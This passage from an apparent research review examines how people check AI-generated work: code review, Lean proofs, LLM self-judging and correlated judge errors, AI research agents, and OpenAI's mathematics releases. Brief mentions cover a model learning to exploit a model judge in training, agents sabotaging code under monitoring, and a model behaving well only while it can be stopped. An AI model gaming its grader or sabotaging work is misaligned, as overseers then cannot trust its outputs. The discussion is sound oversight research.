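| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Total pull requests (early 2025 = 1) | 1 | 3.1 |
| Number of reviewers (early 2025 = 1) | 1 | 1.5 |
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| Reviewed by a person who wrote a comment | 39% | 21% |
| Reviewed by an AI tool | 19% | 84% |

The load per reviewer doubled, and reviewers responded mainly by approving more pull requests without comment. The typical reviewer still wrote about three reviews with comments per month. For every 1,000 pull requests before the change, there were 3,100 by April 2026. Among these, the number with a human review that included a comment rose from roughly 390 to 650. People were examining more code in total, but the number of pull requests with no human review rose ninefold, from roughly 110 to 990.

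This had little visible effect on quality. The share of pull requests that were merged fell slightly, from 91% to 85%, and the share that reversed an earlier change also fell a little. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but warn that both measures miss defects, outages and code that is hard to maintain. A team only reverses a change once somebody notices a problem. Bug fixes per developer also rose faster than pull requests overall (2.6 times compared with 1.8 times, by their estimate). Without the company's bug reports, they can't tell whether these fixes repair old bugs or new ones that AI introduced.

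The missing reviews may not have caught many serious problems anyway, or the damage may take longer to show up. The study can't distinguish between these explanations. It also covers only one company, which didn't limit spending on AI tools, and developers chose when to start using them. He and colleagues attribute only part of the increase to AI. Their main estimate is that AI multiplied each developer's output by 1.46.

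Human review has become less common elsewhere too, though not everywhere. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined the public code of 224 organizations that work on AI. About 80% of pull requests without signs of AI received a formal human review, and the rate was typically 8 percentage points lower for those with such signs. This gap disappears when each contributor's work is weighted appropriately, so a few very active people may account for it. The review rate fell below 30% for one heavily automated group of contributors, whom the study calls fleet operators. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most open-source pull requests that people wrote with AI closed without any explicit review. Those from people with little previous involvement in the code went through faster and with less scrutiny than those from core members.

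Studies disagree about whether AI-written code takes longer to review. At He and colleagues' company, AI-written pull requests took about 20% longer to go from first human review to merge than the same author's other pull requests of similar size from the same month. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that agents' pull requests merged faster on average than people's, possibly because the agents were given narrower tasks. A comparison that doesn't account for size can therefore make AI-written code look easier to review than it is. Both studies found that AI-written code often gets more comments.

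*Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) found no sign that using AI as a reviewer eliminates the difficulty of keeping up with AI-written code. In its survey, 89% of developers said they check whether the AI's comments on a pull request are valid. A company that merges code because an AI tool found nothing wrong is adding that tool to its trusted base, as with Leike's reviewing assistant.

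### What it costs to write a specification

A formal proof covers every input, and a proof kernel can check it without a reviewer's attention. But somebody first has to state precisely what the code should do. John Wentworth considers this the main obstacle. He imagines hiring a contractor who sends back a large amount of C code. He thinks expressing what he wants in a formal language would take at least as much work as writing the code himself, and often he doesn't understand what he wants well enough to try.

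Klaus, Conejero and Tolmach (2026), in *A Rust-to-Lean Verification Pipeline with AI Provers*, provide a practical test of this claim. They work at the company Runtime Verification, and they verified parts of Plonky3 and RISC Zero, two cryptographic projects written in Rust. Such software produces short proofs that a computation ran correctly, so a bug could silently invalidate all of those proofs. The work has four stages:

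1. A tool translates a Rust function into Lean.
2. People write a specification, or take one from a library of formal definitions.
3. People and AI provers write a proof that the function meets the specification.
4. Lean's kernel checks the proof.

#### A function with a ready-made specification

One function *folds* a polynomial, which halves its number of coefficients. For example, *f*(*x*) = 3 + 5*x* + 2*x*² + 4*x*³ has four coefficients. The terms with even powers give 3 + 2*y*, where *y* = *x*², and the terms with odd powers, divided by *x*, give 5 + 4*y*. The program picks a number β and forms (3 + 2*y*) + β(5 + 4*y*), which has two coefficients. With β = 10, its value at *y* = 1 is 5 + 90 = 95.

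The Rust function calculates this value without using the coefficients. It receives only *f*(*x*) and *f*(−*x*), along with β and *x*, and returns

(*f*(*x*) + *f*(−*x*) + β(*f*(*x*) − *f*(−*x*))/*x*) / 2.

At *x* = 1 the two inputs are 14 and −4, and the formula gives the correct value, (10 + 180)/2 = 95. The real function does the same calculation with remainders modulo a prime *p*. It uses 13 arithmetic operations, each of which could produce a result too large for the space available.

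The specification came from ArkLib, a Lean library that already defined folding for polynomials in general. Klaus and colleagues proved that the function returns the value ArkLib's definition gives, and that none of the 13 operations overflows. The proof assumes that *p*² is less than 2^64 and that every input is less than *p*.

Here the specification took much less work than Wentworth predicts, because other people had already written the main definition and could use it for many programs. The proof was harder. No existing lemma was enough to show that the code and the definition agree, so a person had to direct that part.

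The proof also doesn't cover the exact code in Plonky3. The translation tool couldn't handle the original function, which works with many types of numbers, so the team wrote a simpler version for a single type. Klaus and colleagues state that the two are equivalent, but the Lean proof starts from the simpler one, so users have to trust the rewrite as well as the tool that translates Rust into Lean.

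#### A function that is almost its own specification

Another function decides how far to fold in each round. It returns the smallest of three numbers: the maximum allowed, the distance to the final size, and the distance to the next input, if there is one. The team stated six theorems about it. In February 2026 the AI prover Aleph proved that the result never exceeds the maximum allowed, which is one of the six, and that it never exceeds the distance to the final size, which is another. The published proof of the second applies only when there is no next input. The other four still had `sorry` in place of a proof when the report appeared in May.

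A function that always returned 0 would satisfy both theorems that Aleph proved, although it would never fold anything. To rule this out, the specification would have to include something like "return the smallest of these three numbers". That requirement is practically the function itself, so Wentworth is right about this function.

#### What people still had to do

The AI provers handled routine steps well, such as following each branch of an "if" or confirming simple inequalities. People designed the specifications, chose which mathematical definitions to use, and found the *loop invariants*, facts that stay true each time a program repeats a loop. They also decided what to assume about outside software. Much of the remaining work was ordinary engineering, such as getting tools that required different versions of Lean to work together. Klaus and colleagues point out that their evidence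 on AI provers is limited to Aleph's two theorems and some informal experiments.

Wentworth's claim holds for only some kinds of software. A specification can be much shorter than the code when the desired result is simple to describe but computing it quickly takes complicated code, as with sorting, many cryptographic functions and the proof checkers that Philipp's agents built. Most of a shopping website's code consists of separate decisions about what should happen in each case, and a complete specification would have to include them all. The site's owner could still specify a few important properties, such as that no customer can see another's address, and rely on tests and reviews for the rest.

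The New York Times journalist Cade Metz reports that &Truth, Axiom, Logical Intelligence, Anthropic and OpenAI hope to use AI and Lean to extend this kind of verification to ordinary software. Experts need years to verify a program by hand, and these companies aim to do it in hours or days. But Metz notes that somebody must still specify how the program should behave, and that attackers can exploit behavior its designers didn't anticipate. An AI system could also draft the specification, but people would then have to check whether it describes what they want.

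## Language models that grade their own answers

Many requests to a language model, such as those for a short story or a proof in ordinary prose, have no answer key, tests or formal specification. In these cases, developers often use a language model as the checker, sometimes the same model that produced the answer. This helps only if models can recognize good answers that they don't reliably produce.

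### Measuring the gap

Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, define the *generation-verification gap* as the gain in average quality from keeping only the answers that a judge approves:

gap(*f*, *g*) = *J*(*f* filtered by *g*) − *J*(*f*)

Here *f* is the model that answers, *g* is the model that judges, and *J* is the average quality of the answers. The most interesting case is when *f* and *g* are the same model.

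Suppose a model answers a question 100 times and is right 40 times. It then judges its own answers and accepts 36 of the 40 right ones and 24 of the 60 wrong ones. Of the 60 accepted answers, 36 are right, so accuracy rises from 40% to 60%, a gap of 20 percentage points. Song and colleagues also use a *relative* gap, which divides the gain by the largest possible gain. Here the largest possible gain is 60 points, from 40% to 100%, so the relative gap is 20/60, or one third.

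If the model had accepted 90% of the wrong answers as well as 90% of the right ones, the gap would be zero. A positive gap doesn't mean the judge is sound, since 24 of the 60 accepted answers in the example are wrong. It also doesn't mean that judging takes little computation, since Song and colleagues set the same length limit for judgments as for answers.

The tests covered models from 2023 and 2024 that had not yet been trained to follow instructions, with 128 answers per question. On school mathematics problems, the smallest models had no gap under nearly every method of judging, and the relative gap grew with the computing power used in training. On 3,610 trivia questions, the gap for the Qwen-2 models stayed below one percentage point, although the largest answered 41% correctly.

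The 4×4 sudoku results are more surprising, since a few lines of code can check such a grid perfectly. Checking its own grids raised the largest of four Qwen-2 models from 9% to 26% accuracy, but the other three gained essentially nothing.

### Olympiad proofs

*Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu et al., 2025) tested judges on harder mathematics. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 wrote solutions to 80 recent competition problems, most of which asked for a proof instead of a short final answer. Human experts, most with advanced degrees in mathematics, spent more than 500 hours grading 1,860 steps from 200 solutions. They marked a step as wrong if it contained a mistake or relied on an earlier one. By this standard, 1,080 steps were right and 780 were wrong.

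Each of the three models then judged its own solutions. On all but a few problems, it judged a larger share of steps correctly than it had written correctly. Pandit and colleagues conclude that verifying tends to be easier than generating, and that a judge may not need to be as capable as the model it checks.

Beating the solve rate is a low bar, though. A model that gets 58% of its steps right and then approves every step judges 58% of them correctly without catching a single mistake. To do better than its solve rate, it only has to reject more wrong steps than right ones. Claude Sonnet 4 did so, but its published scores on all 200 solutions imply that it accepted about 97% of the right steps and caught only about 44% of the wrong ones.

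The study tested 29 judges, and the weaker ones approved almost everything. The scores for Llama-3.3-70B imply that it accepted 98% of the right steps and caught about 10% of the wrong ones. Models that were better at solving such problems were generally better judges, which makes it less likely that a much weaker model could supervise a stronger one. GPT-5 was the best judge, with an average accuracy of 87% on right and wrong steps, which is useful for finding mistakes but far too low to certify a proof with dozens of steps.

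Giving a judge more time to reason helped considerably. For one open model, gpt-oss-20B, it raised the score from 60 to 71 on a measure that combines accuracy on right and wrong steps. Taking a majority vote among up to 16 quick judgments by the same model barely helped, probably in part because the model repeats its mistakes.

### Facts that a model recognizes but can't recall

For factual questions, the gap between checking an answer and generating one depends on how much text about the fact a model was trained on. In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) invented 150 facts, for example that "Hoibalbali" cures "Blue Striped Axzazari" disease. They trained eight open models on ten differently worded sentences about each fact. During training, they tested whether each model could name the cure, and whether it could accept the right cure and reject a wrong one.

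The models learned to verify a fact before they could produce it. At one stage, a model could judge proposed cures with accuracy well above chance but almost never name the right one. With more training, most models learned to do both and the gap closed. The gap reopened when Davidson and colleagues continued training on unrelated facts, because the models lost the ability to produce the old facts much faster than the ability to recognize them.

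GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash showed a similar pattern on real facts from 2002 to 2024. The researchers asked about S&P 500 closing values, basketball scores and winning lottery numbers, which they expected to have high, medium and low coverage in the training data, respectively. With very little coverage, the models could neither produce nor verify an answer. With somewhat more they could only verify one, and with plenty they could do both. They never fully reached the point of doing both for lottery numbers.

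This doesn't necessarily contradict the trivia result from *Mind the Gap*, where a model chose among its own answers. Davidson and colleagues supplied the answers to be judged. If a model would recognize the right name but never comes up with it, filtering its own answers can't help.

The study also found a systematic fault in how the models judge answers. After the researchers trained them on a changed version of a fact, the models gave only the new answer but accepted both the old and the new one as correct. Someone who used such a model to check a text for outdated claims would miss them.

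### Stories, medical advice and rubrics

A story has no right answer, so developers often give the judge a *rubric*, a list of criteria such as a coherent plot or convincing characters. In *Rubric Curriculum RL*, Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) claim that creative writing also has a generation-verification gap. They had Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters write several stories for the same prompt, compare every pair and choose the story that won most often. The chosen story beat other stories by the same model more than half the time. The advantage grew with the number of stories to choose from and was larger for the larger model.

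However, Motwani and colleagues treated GPT-5.2's verdicts on which story won as the truth. The experiment therefore shows that the Qwen models' preferences agree with GPT-5.2's. This could be because both recognize good writing or because both favor the same mannerisms. The method also takes a lot of checking, since comparing every pair among eight stories requires 28 judgments.

Motwani and colleagues trained the 4-billion-parameter model to write stories, using a fixed copy of the same model as the judge. Three professional annotators then each made 500 comparisons between stories by the trained model and the original, and preferred the trained model's 70.5% of the time. This is good evidence that a model's own judgments can improve its writing, although the comparisons didn't directly test whether judging stories is easier for the model than writing them.

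How the rubric is used in training matters a great deal. When the model was trained on scores from a fixed rubric, its scores climbed steadily but its stories didn't consistently improve. When it trained on only one criterion, such as plot, it kept getting better at that criterion, but the overall quality of its stories peaked after about 100 training steps and then fell. Motwani and colleagues therefore compared stories in pairs instead of scoring each one separately, and added a new criterion every 100 steps. Pairwise comparisons and rubric scores could still conflict, even with the same judge. Claude 4.5 Opus preferred the trained model's stories in 59% of comparisons but gave them a slightly lower average rubric score than the original model's (40.0 against 40.8).

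They also trained a model to answer health questions. Its score on the HealthBench benchmark rose by 14.6%, compared with 8.3% for training on a fixed rubric. On the part of the benchmark where several medical professionals had validated each criterion, the gains were 25.4% and 7.5%. These experts had stated what a good answer should include, but a model still had to decide whether each answer met the criteria.

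Replacing a language model with a different type of judge may not remove the grading errors. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with decision models, which are cheaper and faster for rubric grading, and found that the two often made the same mistakes. Both may read criteria too literally, miss unwritten conventions or give top marks too rarely, and some apparent mistakes may reflect disagreement among the human graders. The data aren't enough to distinguish between these explanations.

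### Asking a model to reconsider

In an early study from 2023, Jie Huang and colleagues found that language models often became less accurate when they reconsidered their reasoning without outside feedback. A model that could reliably judge its own answers should be able to improve them this way. Kaya Stechly and colleagues tested GPT-4 on graph coloring, planning problems and a puzzle in which the player combines four numbers to make 24. GPT-4 did much worse when it criticized its own answers and much better when an exact program checked them. Most of this improvement remained when the program only rejected wrong answers and GPT-4 tried again, so detailed criticism contributed little.

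Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, measured both the errors a model repairs and the right answers it spoils, for 29 open models. If a model is right on a share *a* of questions, repairs a share *r* of its wrong answers and spoils a share *h* of its right ones, its accuracy changes by

(1 − *a*)*r* − *ah*.

Suppose *r*, the share of its wrong answers that a model corrects, is 35%. A model that starts at 20% accuracy corrects 28 answers in every 100, so it gains even if it spoils all 20 of its right ones. A model that starts at 90% corrects only 3.5 in every 100, so it loses accuracy if it spoils more than 3.9% of its right answers. A more accurate model can therefore spoil only a much smaller share of its right answers before revising lowers its accuracy.

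Llama-3.1-8B is close to the first case. On 1,319 school mathematics problems, it corrected 381 wrong answers and made 44 right ones wrong, which raised its accuracy from 17% to 43%. The larger Llama-3.1-70B corrected 122 answers to yes-or-no reading questions but made 159 right ones wrong. Always accepting the revision reduced accuracy for 20 of 28 models on the reading questions, 10 of 28 on school mathematics and 9 of 26 on questions about cause and effect. Zhang also tried five ways of asking for a revision on the reading questions. All five lowered accuracy on average, and more forceful requests to change the answer lowered it more.

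Newer models have made the original question harder to test, because many check their work before giving a first answer. In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) found phrases such as "wait" and "let me check" in 96% of answers by Qwen3 models and 73% by DeepSeek models, compared with 1–2% for older Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models. An extra round of checking may then add little, even if the model is good at correcting itself. Results for models trained to reason still vary. In Zhang's tests, one gained 6.5 percentage points on school mathematics, while another corrected 27 wrong answers but spoiled 31 right ones. However, many of the second model's attempts hit a length limit, and Zhang did not test the leading closed models.

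The errors that remain in a strong model may also be the hardest for it to find. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) describes a 2026 study by Li in which weaker models corrected a larger share of their own mistakes than stronger ones did. *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that when a mistake comes from missing knowledge, a model can't supply that knowledge by criticizing itself.

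### When the judge makes the same mistakes

A judge that makes random errors still provides useful information, but one that is wrong on the same questions as the solver provides much less, because it approves the answers that most need checking.

Lu and colleagues measured this with 37 models on nine sets of questions, including 3-SAT, sudoku, mathematics and general knowledge. They compared the share of correct answers among those the judge accepted with the share among all answers. The gain was smallest when models judged their own answers, somewhat larger with a judge from the same model family, and largest with a judge from another family. Models that were better at solving problems were more likely to accept wrong answers from themselves or from models in the same family. Presumably the reasoning that led a model to a wrong answer also makes that answer look right when the model judges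 it.

Using a judge from another company only partly solves the problem. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Garg and colleagues compared 71 models on more than 14,000 multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, against 33% expected by chance. More accurate models agreed more often, even when they came from different companies. If a judge marks answers by comparing them with its own, it counts these shared mistakes as correct. Kim and colleagues found that such judges overstated the accuracy of models weaker than themselves, especially those from the same company.

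Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested more recent models, which had to pick the better of two responses. On one set of 400 pairs, they got these results:

| Judges | Average accuracy | Correlation between errors | Accuracy of majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five small open models | 66% | 0.20 | 70.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 92% | 0.56 | 93.3% |
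| Six leading models and five small ones | 78% | 0.19 | 91.5% |

Two judges that each err 8% of the time should both be wrong on about 0.6% of the pairs if their errors are independent. The three leading models made the same error 7.7 times as often as independence would predict, or on about 5% of the pairs. So when one was wrong, another was also wrong about 60% of the time. Three such judges provide as much evidence as 1.4 independent ones, by the formula *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*), where *n* is the number of judges and *ρ* is the correlation between their errors. On a second set of pairs, about the safety of responses, their majority vote was right 68% of the time, less than their average individual accuracy of 71%.

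Adding weaker judges made the errors more independent, but a vote among only the three leading models was still the most accurate on the first set. Hossain and colleagues compared judges with one another, not with the model that wrote the answers, so the results from Lu and colleagues are more direct evidence about self-grading.

*The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) found no sign that judges preferred answers from their own model family after allowing for real differences in quality. But a judge without that bias can still accept a wrong answer because it would have made the same mistake.

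### Why P versus NP is a poor analogy

Like Leike, Motwani and colleagues cite P versus NP to support the belief that verification is easier than generation. But an NP checker is sound by definition, while a language model's judgment has no such guarantee. The judge therefore becomes part of the trusted base, along with any faults it shares with the solver.

A check that is easy for a computer program can still be hard for a language model, as the sudoku results show. The measured gap also depends on the model and its training, whereas whether a problem is in NP depends only on the problem. When Song and colleagues repeatedly trained models on answers that the models themselves had approved, the gap nearly disappeared after two or three rounds. In *Peer-Predictive Self-Training for Language Model Reasoning*, Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained three small models using an answer that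 the models produced together, and the average gap shrank by 26–40%.

An NP checker also stays sound when someone searches for answers that will fool it, but a model in training can learn to exploit a model judge, as in the Qwen Team's web-page experiment. Even without such training, a noisy judge reduces the benefit of searching. In a simulation by Reddy M and Karmakar, selecting the best of 4,096 candidates with a judge whose scores had a correlation of 0.5 with true quality gave only half the improvement of selecting with a sound checker.

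Finally, an NP checker receives a certificate, while a model judge often sees only an answer and has to work out whether that answer is right. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (Chandak, Goel and colleagues, 2025) measured how much having the correct answer helps a judge grade responses to difficult mathematics questions. On its scale, 1 means perfect agreement with the true grades and 0 means agreement no better than chance. DeepSeek-V3, with 671 billion parameters, scored 0.72 without the correct answer and 0.98 with it. A model with only 1.7 billion parameters scored 0.97 with the correct answer.

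### Which explanations researchers have tested

The best-tested explanation is that models need less exposure to a fact to recognize it than to recall it. Davidson and colleagues controlled what their models were trained on and saw the gap between recognition and recall appear and then disappear. Their result is weak evidence about proofs or stories, where a model has to do more than retrieve a fact.

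For creative writing, Motwani and colleagues suggest that a writer must search through a vast number of possible stories, while a judge only has to rank the ones it is given. Their experiments are consistent with this idea but don't isolate it, because any judge whose preferences roughly match GPT-5.2's would get similar results. They also cite learning theory to argue that a judge can be a simpler function than a writer and so needs fewer examples to learn, but they don't test this separately.

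A multiple-choice test can make a model seem much better at recognizing right answers than it is, because the options alone can contain clues. Chandak and colleagues trained a small model to choose the right option without seeing the question. It was right 83% of the time on a two-option version of TruthfulQA, and 41% of the time on MMLU-Pro, where guessing among ten options would give 10%. The experiment doesn't show how far similar clues help a model judge its own free-form answers.

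Lu and colleagues suggest that newer models gain so little from grading themselves because they have already checked their work while solving. They counted phrases such as "wait" and compared models before and after reasoning training. The training reduced the gains from self-grading and increased the gains from judging answers from other model families. This supports their explanation, but the training changes much more than how often a model checks its work.

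## Research papers and other work with no agreed test

Conferences and journals give reviewers a form to fill in, but the verdict on a research paper depends on an expert's opinion of whether its conclusions follow, whether they are new and whether they matter. Leike's plan to have AI systems do most alignment research relies on people being able to form such opinions reliably, and much faster than they could do the research.

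### Two research questions given to AI agents

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave an AI agent the central question of each of two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The papers were not yet public, so the agent couldn't look up the answers. One of each paper's authors, who had already spent months on the question, then reviewed the agent's work on a conference review form.

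One question was whether people can break a language model's personality down into separate traits and control each by changing the model's weights. The other was how to build a detector that warns when a model for data tables is losing accuracy because new data differ from the old. This is difficult because nobody has the right answers for the new data yet, and many changes in the data don't reduce accuracy.

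Both agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8. Each had six days, $3,000 for calls to the model, and further credit for experiments on graphics processors. They searched the literature, ran hundreds of experiments, repaired crashing machines and wrote complete papers, which both reviewers rejected.

| Criterion | Personality traits | Data tables |
|---|---|---|
| Quality | 2 of 4 | 1 of 4 |
| Clarity | 1 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
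| Significance | 2 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| Originality | 3 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| Overall | 2 of 6 | 1 of 6 |
| Reviewer's confidence | 4 of 5 | 5 of 5 |

The agent working on data tables tried several signals from inside the model. None gave a useful warning, and the agent concluded that no such signal could. The reviewer, Viet Nguyen, called this a "proof by example" fallacy. The agent also recommended a detector that uses only the model's outputs. Nguyen recognized it as either one existing method or part of another, but couldn't tell which because the description was too muddled. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the detector scored 0.76 on artificial changes in the data and 0.60 on real ones.

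The other agent trained a model on formal text, for example, and then measured formality mainly by counting words from a list of formal vocabulary. A model that had only picked up the vocabulary would score well, and the reviewer, David Africa, called the measure weak and potentially circular. He also saw no principled reason for the five traits the agent had chosen.

The agents supplied code to reproduce their results. Someone who ran it could confirm the numbers but would not find these faults, which lie in what the agents chose to measure and what they concluded from it.

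#### How the work went wrong

Both reviewers thought the agents' first hypotheses were reasonable and close to their own early ideas. But the agents dropped the ambitious ones after small experiments and never started over. One agent planned 42 hours of open-ended exploration but settled on an approach after five. Both finished with more than half of their model budget unspent. Both papers also exceeded the nine-page limit, which alone would have led NeurIPS to reject them without review.

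Each agent could send its paper to a reviewing agent that saw only the finished document. In fifteen rounds of revision, this reviewer never recommended acceptance. It raised many of the faults that the human experts later found, including the unjustified conclusion that there was "no signal" because a few signals had failed. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims.

Kirgis and colleagues take this as a sign that models can judge research better than they can do it. But they can't establish how accurate the reviewing agent was, because both papers were bad and a reviewer that rejects everything would have looked just as good. The reviewing agent was also too mild. It mostly returned "weak reject" and listed the fatal faults among many minor ones. An outside tool, the Stanford Agentic Reviewer, recommended accepting early drafts, and both agents cited this in their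 final reports.

Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written them. They may also have preferred their own approach. Africa complained that the agent had missed the point of his team's paper. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of them doubt AI will soon improve itself into a runaway superintelligence, which could have influenced how they designed the study and read the logs. They repeated the data-table question with GPT-5.6 Sol and found much the same failures, but both companies have since released stronger models. The study is better evidence of how much work it takes to judge research than of what the newest agents can do.

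### The 722 manuscripts

Mathematics has a clearer standard, because a proof is either valid or not. But an expert still has to read the proof unless somebody formalizes it. In February 2026 several AI companies and researchers tried First Proof, a set of ten research-level problems. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) acknowledged that correctness was hard to establish without expert review. Scientific American reported that experts questioned several credible-looking solutions almost as soon as the official answers came out.

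Eight months later, on 6 October, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, in 372 groups of related results. According to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*, the company had given the model about 4,000 problems and published the results it judged significant enough. The average result used about as much computing power as three hours of ChatGPT Pro reasoning.

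Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026), from late November, reports that about 42% of the main results came with Lean proofs. For the others, readers have only the model's prose.

OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts one day after the release. A wrong sign invalidated a central argument in one of them, and the other two depended on it, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). OpenAI also revised fourteen others, repairing proofs and correcting claims. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports OpenAI's statement that an internal audit found the problems, but Infobae cites Scientific American as saying that outside experts spotted the error behind the withdrawals.

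These 17 manuscripts make up 2.4% of the release. That figure covers only faults already found, so the real error rate could be much higher. Andrew Sutherland, who also checked the Riemann proof, expects most of the results to be right or repairable but thinks some proofs contain errors, possibly serious ones. He worries mainly about proofs without a Lean version. He also wants OpenAI to publish the problems its model failed to solve.

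The mathematician Kevin Buzzard looked at thirty of the collection's manuscripts in number theory, his own field. According to Infobae, he found seven relevant, and only one had a formal proof. Alex Townsend of Cornell University thinks OpenAI should have announced the formally verified manuscripts first. The advisory group of mathematicians that OpenAI consulted about the release has not endorsed the results.

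Poor writing makes checking slower. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), Melissa Lee of Monash University describes a senior colleague who tried to read the manuscript on one of his favorite problems and found it so unintelligible that, as a journal editor, he would have thrown it away. The quality varies, though. Hector Pasten of the Pontifical Catholic University of Chile noticed that the manuscripts he looked at cited other people's work better.

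### The Yang–Mills proof

On 26 October OpenAI announced a proof about Yang–Mills theory, the framework physicists use to describe three of the four fundamental forces. One of the Clay Institute's million-dollar problems is to prove rigorously that the theory exists and has a "mass gap", meaning it predicts no massless particles. OpenAI claimed to have proved only that the theory exists.

The model had produced a proof in ordinary language by 9 September, and a Lean version was complete on 16 October. OpenAI gave the material to a committee of five physicists chaired by David Gross instead of publishing it. The mathematical physicist Peter Woit reports in a blog post, *Secret Unified Physics Slop*, that a group of mathematicians advising OpenAI called for the material's immediate release.

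The committee's members describe checking whether the definitions and statements in Lean match the usual ones in physics and mathematics (Douglas, Gross and colleagues, 2026, *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory*). They didn't begin by reading all 1,147 pages of the written proof. They declared themselves satisfied on 10 November, fifteen days after the announcement. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* reports that the Lean code is about a million lines long and quotes the committee as saying "we do not claim to fully understand" the written proof.

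Checking only the statement still took expert work. In a later report, Douglas and colleagues explain that the formal theorem OpenAI first offered was slightly too weak to show that the constructed theory was Yang–Mills theory. They had to write stronger tests, which the proof passed. They also found that the proof doesn't properly credit the earlier work it depends on. On 25 November they released all the remaining material they had, marked as unassessed, and promised assessments later.

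Woit does not accept any of this as half a solution to the prize problem. The official problem statement excludes proofs that show only that a series of approximations has some limit, without establishing enough about what that limit is like. In *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt* he argues that OpenAI's proof is of this kind. Arthur Jaffe, who wrote the problem statement with Edward Witten, sat on the committee, and Witten calls the proof a "very important milestone". So experts still disagree about whether the theorem answers the official question.

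OpenAI also claimed to have constructed a "unified completion of the Standard Model", the accepted theory of particle physics. Woit points out in *The Shepherds Release the Flock* that the construction has no Higgs field, which the Standard Model needs to give particles their mass. He calls the committee's assessments of this part highly incomplete. His objection is much easier to check than the manuscript, because a physicist only has to see whether the construction includes a Higgs field.

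### Correct but not understood

Woit adds in the comments below his post that if an unreadable mathematical paper comes with a Lean proof of something new and important, readers know it contains something worth finding. A physics manuscript without such a proof gives them no reason to make the effort. A formal proof therefore helps experts decide what to read, even if they still don't understand the argument.

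Some mathematicians complain that a correct proof they can't follow teaches them nothing. The number theorist Dongryul Kim has mixed feelings. According to 72news.ru's *FT* (2026), which relays a Financial Times article, one of OpenAI's October manuscripts proves a special case of the Hodge conjecture. This simplified Kim's research by removing technical obstacles, but in late November the proof was still unchecked, and Kim didn't know whether anyone understood it. Ana Caraiani of Imperial College says in the same article that mathematicians need to know not just that something is true, but why.

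The computer scientist Henry Yuen studies games in which the players share quantum entanglement. In 2016 he proved that their chance of winning many copies of a game at once falls at least polynomially with the number of copies, but he left open whether it falls exponentially. An OpenAI model has now produced a proof that it does. In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, Yuen presumes that the proof is correct because there is supposedly a Lean version, and is pleased that it starts where his own paper stopped. He expects to need time to digest it, and finds the accompanying account of the model's reasoning "interesting but opaque".

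How much this matters depends on what people want from a result. Kim can use a theorem without understanding its proof, as long as the theorem is true, but a mathematician who wants to adapt the method to another problem has to understand it. People may still learn something later from a proof that nobody understands today, as Yuen expects they will from this one, but somebody will have to work to understand it even after a checker has approved it.

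### Whether people can delegate alignment research

In 2022, John Wentworth and Paul Christiano disagreed about how easy checking is in general, in a discussion of halting programs. Wentworth returned to the disagreement in 2024, when he compared his views on AI with Christiano's. This time his example was consumer goods, which he argued are full of flaws that buyers don't notice.

Someone can own a desk lamp for years without realizing that its flicker gives them headaches, even though they use it every day, they can read reviews, and competing companies would profit from offering a better one. If buyers don't notice the flicker, the manufacturer has little reason to fix it. Similarly, a company that selects AI research by whether it impresses reviewers can't select against flaws that the reviewers miss. In alignment research, such a flaw could lead people to trust a dangerous system.

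The reply to Wentworth is that checking only has to be easier than making. The lamp's owner may have missed the flicker, but would probably have built a worse lamp. People who do alignment research themselves also make mistakes they don't notice. Some product flaws persist even though buyers notice them, because buyers won't pay more to have them fixed.

A made-up example shows what each side gets right. Suppose a team can either write 10 sound papers a year or review 100 AI-written ones, half of which are sound. If the reviewers accept all the sound papers and reject 80% of the unsound ones, they accept 60 papers, of which 50 are sound. That is five times as many sound papers as the team could have written, which supports the reply. But one in six accepted papers is unsound, and the team doesn't know which ones. If the AI's mistakes are so hard to see that the reviewers reject only 20% of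 the unsound papers, 44% of the accepted papers are unsound.

That risk may be acceptable for a paper suggesting new experiments, because the experiments will expose many bad ideas. It is far too high for a paper that is the only reason to believe a powerful system is safe. Christiano's side has the better argument about whether delegation can speed up research, but Wentworth's is stronger on whether the result is safe to rely on without further tests.

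#### Which research people can evaluate

Joe Carlsmith's 2025 essay *Can we safely automate alignment research?* narrows the dispute by separating empirical from conceptual research. An empirical paper might report how often a monitor catches an AI agent that sabotages code. Other researchers can repeat the experiment with new kinds of sabotage. A conceptual paper might argue that a model that behaves well while people can stop it will still behave well when they can't. Nobody can safely test that claim by experiment, so reviewers have to judge the argument.

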